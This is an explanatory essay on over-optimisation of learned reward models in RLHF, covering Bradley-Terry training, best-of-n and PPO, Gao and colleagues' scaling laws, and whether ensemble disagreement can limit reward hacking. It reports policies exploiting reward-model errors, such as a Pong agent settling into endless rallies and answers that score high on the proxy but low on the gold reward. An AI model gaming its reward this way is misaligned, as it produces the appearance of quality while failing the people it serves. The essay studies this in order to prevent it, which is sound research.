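# Ensemble disagreement as a limit on over-optimising learned reward models

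## Learned reward models and what happens when they are over-optimised

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgements and then use it in place of human raters because it can score millions of responses, far more than a team of people could. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts language models towards answers that people prefer. The policy is the model whose outputs the reward model scores. The true reward is what the score is meant to measure, such as the raters' considered judgement. The proxy reward is the score itself, which developers maximise because they cannot collect the true reward for so many responses.

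Up to a point, raising the proxy reward also raises the true reward. A strong enough search then starts to find responses that the reward model scores wrongly, and the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. This is called over-optimisation. One proposed limit is to train an ensemble of reward models for the same task and distrust any response that its members score very differently. Whether that can work depends on where the scores come from and how searching for high scores goes wrong.

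### Fitting scores to comparisons

People find it easier to choose between two responses than to grade one, so the training data usually consist of pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed hired labellers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

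P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and the difference in scores is the log odds of the preference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. The loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down until the predicted probabilities match the labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used the same loss but had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty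 methods from ETH Zurich, still treats Bradley-Terry training as the standard.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt does not change any predicted probability. The data therefore determine the scores only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt does no harm when there is only one model, because a search compares responses to the same prompt and the constant cancels. It does matter in an ensemble. Suppose one member scores two responses 1 and 3, and another scores them 11 and 13. Both predict the same preference with the same confidence, but their scores for each response differ by 10, so a naive measure of disagreement would be misleadingly high. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median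 or minimum of an ensemble is meaningless under these conditions. They add a small term to the loss, proportional to (r(preferred) + r(rejected))², which pulls the two scores of each pair towards opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* includes a term of the same form. The InstructGPT team and Stiennon and colleagues used a simpler method, shifting each reward model so that human-written reference responses scored 0 on average. This removes one constant for the whole model but not the separate constants for each prompt.

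### Two ways to search for a high score

The simplest search method is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change, but the selected responses follow a new distribution. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far this distribution has moved from the initial one. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the output's new probability to its initial probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

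For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose we rank all possible outputs by score, and let u be the share of the initial policy's probability that lies at or below a given output. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, where log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. For n = 12,500, the logarithm is 9.43 and the fraction is almost 1, so the divergence is about 8.4 nats. Doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats, so the number of samples needed rises quickly with KL divergence.

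*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above fails in this case because u is no longer spread evenly. If no single output has probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For paragraphs of text, δ is tiny and the formula is accurate at the values of n in common use, but for one-word answers δ can be large and the formula can substantially overestimate the KL.

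Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The standard algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly draws responses, scores them and adjusts the network in limited steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for distance from the initial policy, so that the quantity to maximise is

average proxy reward − λ · KL(policy ‖ initial policy).

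In practice, the code estimates the KL token by token as the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this objective as the typical one because a policy trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the KL term is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

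The policy that maximises this objective gives each response its initial probability times e^(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The penalty weight λ therefore sets how strongly a score changes a response's probability, and the effect is equally strong whether or not the score is correct.

### A gold reward model in place of the humans

Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation with human judges in 2020. They optimised policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference. Each point on a curve of human preference against optimisation requires a batch of human comparisons,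 which makes it hard to produce many such curves.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They called it the gold reward model and defined the true reward as its score. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and measured the gold score at every stage, which required only computing time. To make scores comparable, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0.

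Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the response with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top response among 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole answer above "A sponge". It has errors of its own, which the setup treats as truth by construction. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation is that the experiment doesn't cover the mismatch between labels and what people actually want.

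### The shape of the curves

KL behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score R against its square root, d = √KL. Two formulas fitted:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are positive, depend on the reward model, and have separate values for each method. Roughly, α measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation bends the curve down.

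Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), or a KL of α²/(4β²), and the gold score there is α²/(4β). (α/(2β) is the distance at the peak, although a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) The score returns to 0, no better than the initial policy, at d = α/β, which is four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times that distance. The score returns to 0 at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

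With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at 6.25 nats, which takes roughly 1,400 draws, and would undo all its gains only at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion. The number of draws required is enough to keep best-of-n from the worst of the decline. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

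The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and its predictions held when they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at the origin, which cannot be right, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later applied this curve to methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It fitted the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The rise and fall is a robust finding, though the logarithm used to describe it may be only a convenience.

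### What moved the peak, and what did not

Larger proxy reward models did better. For both search methods, β fell smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit all sizes, so the only effect of a larger reward model was a later and higher peak.

More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, which corresponds to a validation loss of 0.693. New comparisons helped more than repeated ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost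 the same gap between proxy and gold score.

The most important result for ensembles is that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward the policy reached at a given KL but left the gold score at that KL unchanged. Runs with different penalties traced the same gold curve, and a stronger penalty only made the run settle earlier along it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO runs. The result does, however, fit the closed-form solution above, which penalises distance equally in every direction. Eisenstein and colleagues object more generally that KL regularisation does not address errors in the reward model, and that ideally the policy would move far from its starting point wherever the improvement is certain.

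KL is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which adds KL without changing either score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. When the gold score was plotted against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

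Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mostly to responses leaving the range on which the reward model was trained. As optimisation proceeds, patterns that held inside that range, such as longer answers being better, stop holding. Noise in the scores would not be enough to make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, with the true reward and the noise both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, only Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) points of true reward. That is half a point if the variances are equal, and it is never negative.

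This explanation implies that fresh labels should help, and the curve gives a rough estimate of how much. If a reinforcement learning run is split into k stages, with a new reward model trained before each, the final gold score rises by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay fixed and that distances add up across stages. The paper did not test these assumptions, and they must fail for large k.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

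The 2022 experiments did not yield a formula for the role of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias argue that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in true reward grows like √min{log M, K}.

The theory treats the responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and it puts two ceilings on the gain. The first is that a policy within K nats of the initial one can gain at most σ√(2K), no matter how much information it has. This agrees with the early straight-line rise in d that the 2022 curve shows for best-of-n. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about the others, so the best a policy can do is pick the best response among those 2M that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of that many normal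 draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, and if a share p of all responses suits a given prompt, the ceiling is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower ceiling limits the gain, so the KL budget should grow like log M. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one only increases exposure to the proxy's errors.

The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers found the peak gold score under best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, essentially the same as log M (99.0%) and more than √M (80.3%) or M (57.1%). For the two larger proxies, √log M fit significantly better than log M. When the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, the fit for the smallest proxy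 dropped to about 95%, with log M very slightly better than √log M. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth than for the square root. They also used no human labels, and they approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed pool of 8,192 responses rather than training a policy.

The theory's ideal proxy gives every response its expected true reward given the comparisons. A response that the data do not cover gets the average score, so a search does not favour it. As the KL budget grows, the true reward levels off but never falls. A real reward model can instead give a very high score to a response unlike anything in its training data.

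### Gaps in the data and noise in the labels

A reward model does not indicate which of its scores are poorly supported by its data. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. One is noise in the labels. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so even a perfect reward model with unlimited data would often have to predict a probability of around 70% that one response is preferred to another. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. A single reward model's scores do not distinguish between the two. When two responses get nearly equal scores, the training data may show that labellers are evenly split on such pairs, or it may contain nothing like either response.

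An ensemble of reward models offers a way to distinguish a well-documented toss-up between two responses from a comparison that the training data leave open. In a well-documented toss-up, every model should give the two responses nearly equal scores. When the data leave the answer open, the scores should spread, because many settings of a network's parameters usually fit the same finite dataset about equally well but can differ on new inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues found this pattern when they trained 25 reward models of each size on the same task. Models of the same size had nearly identical accuracies on held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet two models whose pretraining had started from different random seeds picked different winners from the same 16 summaries more than half the time, and their rankings diverged further as reinforcement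 learning changed the policy.

Ensemble members do disagree on responses that optimisation produces. But this disagreement can limit over-optimisation only if the members differ on the responses that are wrongly scored, and fitting them to the same data does not guarantee that. For example, five networks that have all learned to favour long answers will agree on a high score for an answer that is much too long.

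## How ensemble members are made to differ, and what bootstrapping adds

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the examples. Two training runs with the same data and the same random choices produce the same network, apart from small differences that some chips introduce. Disagreement between ensemble members therefore comes only from what differed in their training.

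A reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model. Developers replace its last layer with a new one that outputs a score, give the new layer random weights, and train the whole network on comparisons. Ensemble members can differ in the sample of comparisons, their order, the random weights of the new layer, and the pretrained model. Members that start from one pretrained model and differ only in the random seed of fine-tuning (the number from which the computer generates its random choices) form a finetune ensemble. In a pretrain ensemble, each member also has its own pretraining run with a different seed, which takes far more compute.

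### Resampling the comparisons

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 to estimate how much a result would change if someone collected the data again. Collecting new data is usually too expensive, so the bootstrap draws new datasets from the existing data. Each new dataset consists of N random draws with replacement from the N original comparisons, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. Training each ensemble member on a different new dataset shows how much the scores depend on which comparisons happened to be in the original data.

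The cost is that each member sees only part of the data. One draw misses a given comparison with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability

(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 0.368.

On average, a bootstrap sample contains 63.2% of the distinct comparisons in the dataset. With a dataset of 100,000, each member is trained on about 63,200 distinct comparisons, and repeats make up the other 36,800 in its sample. Any two members share about 40,000 comparisons.

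Bootstrapping is informative because each sample leaves out some comparisons. Suppose one comparison carries a wrong label, and the networks are large enough to memorise it. Members trained on the full dataset can all memorise the same mistake. With five bootstrap samples, there is a 90% chance that at least one member was trained without it (1 − 0.632^5), and that member's scores may then differ from the others'. Bootstrapping does not help with a mistake that runs through the whole dataset. If labellers generally favour long answers, every bootstrap sample contains that preference in about the same proportion.

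### Disagreement as a guide to which labels to collect

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used bootstrap samples when scaling learning from human comparisons up to deep reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the clip in which better things happened. A reward model learned from these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula while the policy trained on its scores.

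The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three small networks. Each member trained on its own bootstrap sample, with 1/e of the data held out for validation. The researchers normalised each member's scores separately, to a mean of 0 and a fixed standard deviation, and used the average of the normalised scores as the reward. People compared clips from different points in a game, so the comparisons left only one constant per member undetermined, rather than one per prompt. Normalising was therefore enough to make the members comparable.

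Christiano and colleagues used the members' disagreement to choose which clips people should compare, a practice known as active learning, and not to calculate the reward. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each member predict which clip in a pair a person would prefer, and asked people to compare the pairs with the highest variance in predictions.

To test whether choosing pairs by variance helped, Christiano and colleagues reran the system without individual components, using simulated labels derived from the true reward. The robotics tasks had 700 labels and five runs per condition, and the Atari games had 5,500 labels and three runs. In some tasks, choosing pairs by variance did worse than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving later summarised the results as an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues called the method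 a crude approximation and wrote that, ideally, they would estimate how useful each label would be. For example, the members may disagree on a pair that shows behaviour the policy will never repeat, so a label for it would be of little use.

They also tested a single reward model in place of the ensemble. A single model has no disagreement to guide its choice of pairs, so this version chose them at random. It therefore differs from the full system in two ways, and the effect of averaging alone can be seen only by comparing it with the ensemble that also used random pairs.

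In another ablation, which bears more directly on over-optimisation, the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training. The Pong policy then sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The ablations removed one component at a time, so the reward was presumably still an average over three members. If so, averaging did not stop the policy from exploiting gaps in the early labels, but collecting labels throughout training did.

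### Why later work dropped the bootstrap

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained every ensemble member on the whole dataset. Each network started from different random weights and processed the examples in a different order. These two differences were enough to produce good uncertainty estimates, and the paper recommends five members by default. Training the members on bootstrap samples made the results worse.

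Bootstrapping is a good way to make ensemble members differ when the learning method gives the same answer every time it runs on the same data. Neural networks already reach different solutions from different random starts. Resampling their training data adds some further variety, but each member then misses about 37% of the distinct examples. Averaging over members can cancel their individual errors, but not a weakness they all share because each has seen too little data.

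Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, measured how much accuracy the ordinary bootstrap loses on eight regression problems, in which a network predicts a number. They fitted a simple model to each real dataset and generated 100 new datasets from that model, treating it as the truth so that they knew the correct answer everywhere. On data about the strength of concrete, the ordinary bootstrap had a typical error of 12.5, against 10.4 for an ensemble trained on the full data. The bootstrap's error was larger on all eight problems, by 3% to almost 40%.

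The bootstrap's uncertainty estimates were also worse. An 80% confidence interval should contain the true value 80% of the time, for every input. The bootstrap's intervals were further from that target than the full-data ensemble's in all eight problems. On the concrete data, the bootstrap scored 0.33 on this measure and the full-data ensemble scored 0.08, where lower is better.

Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, also saw no improvement from bootstrap samples when they trained networks to infer the strength of gravity from measurements of a pendulum. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, found that bootstrap samples lowered accuracy in image and text classification. They describe a trade-off between making networks more random and keeping each one accurate.

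None of these experiments used preference data, and how much bootstrapping harms reward models probably depends on the size of the dataset. A bootstrap sample from 3,000 comparisons contains only about 1,900 distinct ones, too few for the reward models of Gao and colleagues to do much better than chance. The harm could therefore be severe at that scale, but it should be mild with 100,000 comparisons, of which a bootstrap sample contains about 63,200. If the attainable gain in true reward grows like √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues argue, that reduction lowers the gain by about 2%. The case against bootstrapping is therefore weaker for large preference datasets than the early results suggest, although bootstrapping still has to add something that random seeds do not.

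### What a random start changes

It was unclear at first why random starts work so well. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, studied image classifiers trained from different random initial weights. The finished networks reached similar accuracy, but their weights had almost nothing in common and they made different predictions. Snapshots from a single training run agreed closely with one another, and so did networks made by perturbing a finished network's weights, even by a large amount.

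The difference was largest on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers took networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, showed them images of house numbers, and measured how far each network's predicted probabilities lay from the group's average. This spread was 0.384 for networks with separate random starts, 0.153 for snapshots from one run, and 0.034 for one of the perturbation methods.

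Varying only the network's random starting weights or only the order of the data also made the predictions differ, and the starting weights had the larger effect. Order mattered more when training took larger steps, because each batch of examples changed the weights more.

Even with separate starts, the networks tended to fail on the same images. If two classifiers are each right on 90% of images from ten categories and their mistakes are unrelated, they should disagree on about 19% of images. The networks disagreed less often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated.

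In these experiments, every weight started at random. In a finetune ensemble of reward models, only the last layer starts at random, and the rest of the network starts from identical values. A comparison by Fort and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. They tested a method that finds several solutions one after another in a single training run. On both datasets they tried, these solutions were less diverse than networks trained from separate starts, and they suspected that the shared starting point was the reason.

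### Training randomness and sampling error

It is tempting to read the spread of an ensemble as a sampling error, like the margin of error in an opinion poll. For members trained on the same data, that reading is wrong. Sluijterman and colleagues model the prediction of member i as

prediction = true value + data error + training error of member i.

The data error arises because the dataset is finite and noisy. All members share it, so it does not show in their disagreement. If there are M members, the variance of the error in their average is

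data variance + (training variance)/M.

Adding members shrinks only the second term, the training variance. For the concrete data, the researchers estimated a data variance of 6.0 and a training variance of 6.5. The average of five members would then have an error variance of about 7.3, or a standard deviation of 2.7, and adding more members could not bring the standard deviation below about 2.5. The members' own scores would also have a standard deviation of about 2.5, which seems to estimate the error well only because the two variances happen to be almost equal.

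In a larger simulation based on protein data, the data variance was the larger of the two variances below 5,000 examples and remained substantial well above that. It fell more slowly than standard theory predicts, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Sluijterman and colleagues also trained large networks on seven points of pure noise. Ensemble members trained on the same labels all memorised the same noise, so their disagreement almost vanished at those points.

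One method trains each ensemble member on the full dataset. It then returns to a copy saved 70% of the way through training and repeats the rest using labels simulated from the trained member's predictions. The change in predictions gives an estimate of the data error. The method requires 30% more training and improved the confidence intervals in seven of the eight problems tested. It applies only to regression because each network must output both a prediction and an estimate of the noise.

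Jain and Bates (2025) made a similar separation for classifiers in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy indicates how undecided a prediction is. For a choice between two options, it is 0 if the prediction is certain and about 0.69 nats if it is 50%. If two members both predict 50%, the measure is 0, because their predictions are uncertain but identical. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is again 50%, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, so the measure is 0.37. When the members' predicted probabilities differ only slightly, the measure is approximately their variance divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability.

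Jain and Bates proved that a bootstrap ensemble estimates this uncertainty correctly when the dataset is large enough. The proof assumes that the network can represent the truth exactly and that the data determine its weights uniquely, and they concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

They then split the uncertainty into two parts. For one image dataset, they made ten randomly reweighted versions of the training data and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. Differences among networks trained on the same version come from training randomness, and differences between the versions' averages come from the data. They repeated this on three other tasks, with smaller groups for the largest task.

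| Task | Data part as a multiple of the training part | Approximate share of training randomness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 0.21 | 83% |
| ImageNet (1.28 million images) | 0.50 | 67% |
| Skin lesions (900 images) | 0.55 | 65% |
| News topics (120,000 articles) | 0.42 | 70% |

Training randomness had a larger effect than the data in every task. The news task is the closest to a reward model, since it involved fine-tuning a small pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialised last layer. The data's true contribution is probably even smaller, because averaging over a group of networks leaves some of their training variance, which this calculation counts as an effect of the data. The ImageNet groups had four networks, so a quarter of the training variance remained, which could explain about half of the 0.50.

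An ordinary ensemble trained on the full dataset gave an uncertainty 83% to 94% as large as the training part of the total uncertainty, and the two ranked test inputs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. Jain and Bates take this as the reason such ensembles work without a bootstrap, because they capture most of that total.

Dataset size does not fully explain why Sluijterman and colleagues found a larger role for the data, because training randomness still dominated in the skin-lesion task, which had only 900 images. The two groups also defined the data's contribution differently, as Sluijterman and colleagues redrew only the labels, whereas Jain and Bates reweighted whole examples. The balance between data and training randomness seems to depend on the task and the network, and none of these papers measured it for a reward model.

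When all members of a reward model ensemble are trained on one dataset, the spread of their scores shows how much a score would change if the developers ran the training again on the same comparisons. It indicates how much the score would change with different comparisons only if inputs that are sensitive to the seed also tend to be sensitive to the data. Jain and Bates suggest that developers who want less uncertainty may do better to enlarge the ensemble than to collect more data. That is reasonable advice for improving an average prediction, but it does little against over-optimisation. Extra members average away the errors that their disagreement already reveals, but the error from the shared data stays in the average score, where a search can exploit it.

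These measurements also used test inputs that resembled the training data, but optimisation moves the policy towards responses unlike that data. Caldeira and Nord tested their ensembles on pendulums outside the range of the training data, and found that the uncertainty estimates from the ensembles and from the two other methods they tried rose too little. Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using confidence intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs, because the assumptions behind the intervals fail where data are scarce.

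### Reward models fine-tuned from one language model

Gleave and Irving tested in 2022 whether an ensemble could show where a language reward model was likely to be wrong. Each member started from the same pretrained model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher, with a new random last layer. They trained the members on comparisons of Reddit summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. For each member, they gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability and kept that weight throughout training.

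This is a variant of the bootstrap, which usually weights each comparison by the number of times it appears in the sample. Jain and Bates used continuous weights instead, because they expected a network to fit the data better if no example was missing entirely. In all three schemes the weights have a mean of 1 and, for large datasets, a variance of about 1, but the schemes leave out very different amounts of data.

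| Scheme | Possible weights | Distinct examples each member sees | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing with replacement | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | 63% | Christiano and colleagues |
| Coin flip | 0 or 2 | 50% | Gleave and Irving |
| Continuous weights | any positive number | 100% | Jain and Bates |
| No resampling | 1 | 100% | Lakshminarayanan and colleagues |

Gleave and Irving first used the disagreement for active learning. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random from the training set and revealed the human label only for the one on which the members' predicted probabilities had the highest variance. They repeated this until they had 4,096 labels. They also tried picking the comparison whose prediction was closest to 50%, and following the scores of a single randomly chosen member. With a model of 417 million parameters and five random seeds, none of these methods was significantly better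 than choosing comparisons at random. The setup may understate the benefit of active learning, because they could only select from existing pairs of summaries, not generate more informative ones.

The result could mean that the disagreement was a poor guide to errors, or that all the comparisons were about equally informative. To find out which, the researchers replaced the human labellers with a reward model trained on all the human data, much like the gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They drew labels from its predicted probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data. Since they knew the correct probability for every comparison, they could measure each ensemble's error directly, as the KL divergence between its prediction and the correct probability.

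Disagreement was only weakly related to this error. The rank correlation was 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42, the highest value found, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in the ranking of errors. Resampling the data raised the correlation slightly but not significantly, and the number of members had a larger effect. The ensembles' average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated: when they gave one summary a 70% chance of being preferred, human labellers preferred it about 70% of the time. An ensemble's average predictions can therefore give an accurate overall error rate even when disagreement among its members does little to identify which predictions are wrong.

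Small ensembles are weak partly because they give a very rough estimate of disagreement, even when the underlying spread is informative. If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from three members has a standard deviation as large as the true variance. With 42 members, the standard deviation falls to 22% of the true variance.

A correlation of 0.36 is also not as weak as it looks, because even a perfect estimate of uncertainty would not correlate perfectly with the errors. A very uncertain prediction is sometimes right by luck. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, and their standard deviation typically varies between inputs by a factor of about 1.65 in either direction. Knowing each standard deviation exactly would give a correlation of only about 0.4 with the size of the error (on a logarithmic scale). Gleave and Irving did not report how well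 a perfect estimate would have done on their data, so we cannot tell from the correlation alone how much better an ensemble could do. The failure of active learning is more direct evidence that this disagreement was of little practical use.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the pretrained model has learned, but this also leaves the members little room to differ. The small networks of Christiano and colleagues did not share a pretrained model, which may be why disagreement was more useful there. The 2022 experiments did not test this explanation, since they included no separately pretrained members. Gleave and Irving proposed pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one, and Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models from separate pretraining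 runs the following year. Gleave and Irving also extrapolated from their curves that thousands of members might be enough, which would be feasible only if the members shared most of their weights.

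## When disagreement bounds the error of a reward model

Developers can measure how much ensemble members disagree about a response without asking a human, but they can't measure how far the members' average score is from the true reward. Disagreement helps against over-optimisation only if it indicates the size of that unknown error, so that when the members agree on a response, their average score is close to the true reward. An exact identity connects disagreement and error, but inferring a small error from agreement requires further assumptions.

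### The ambiguity identity

Suppose that M members give a response the scores r₁, …, r_M, with average r̄, and that its true reward is r*. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called the variance of the members' outputs around their average the ambiguity. Krogh and Vedelsby derived the relation

(r̄ − r*)² = average of (rᵢ − r*)² − average of (rᵢ − r̄)².

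The squared error of the average score equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores. To prove this, we can write each member's error as (rᵢ − r̄) + (r̄ − r*), where rᵢ is the member's score, r̄ is the average score and r* is the true reward. When we square this and average over the members, the cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. The result holds however the members were trained.

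Three sets of invented scores for a response with a true reward of 2 show how the terms move.

| Members' scores | Members' average squared error | Disagreement (variance) | Squared error of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 4.67 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 25.67 | 0.67 | 25 |

The identity subtracts disagreement, but more disagreement makes the average more accurate only if the members' own errors stay the same. Spreading the scores from 3, 4, 5 to 1, 4, 7 multiplies the disagreement by nine, but the members' average squared error rises by as much as the disagreement does, so the average score is still wrong by 2.

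Adding 3 to every score leaves the disagreement at 0.67 but raises the squared error of the average from 4 to 25. In general, adding the same amount to every member's score moves r̄ by that amount and leaves every difference rᵢ − r̄ unchanged. If all members overrate long answers by 3 points, they disagree about those answers exactly as much as they would if they rated them correctly.

Because the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, the identity implies that the members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement. Strong disagreement on an input therefore proves that some members are badly wrong there, which makes the input a good candidate for a new label. Krogh and Vedelsby tested this with five small networks that learned a square wave. At each step they picked the example with the largest disagreement among 800 random candidates and added it to the training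 set, and the ensemble's error fell significantly faster than with random examples. To limit over-optimisation, however, weak disagreement would have to prove that the error is small. Krogh and Vedelsby warned that it does not, because strongly biased networks compute similar functions and so agree even outside the training set.

Disagreement between reward models can also be too large, because each model's scores are fixed only up to a constant for each prompt. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports the variance across ten reward models in the scores they gave to preferred responses. The median variance exceeded 3.81 in every dataset, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. Arbitrary constants could account for some of that, so the paper also measures the variance in the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. The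 constants cancel in that difference, and models that differed only by constants would show no variance.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

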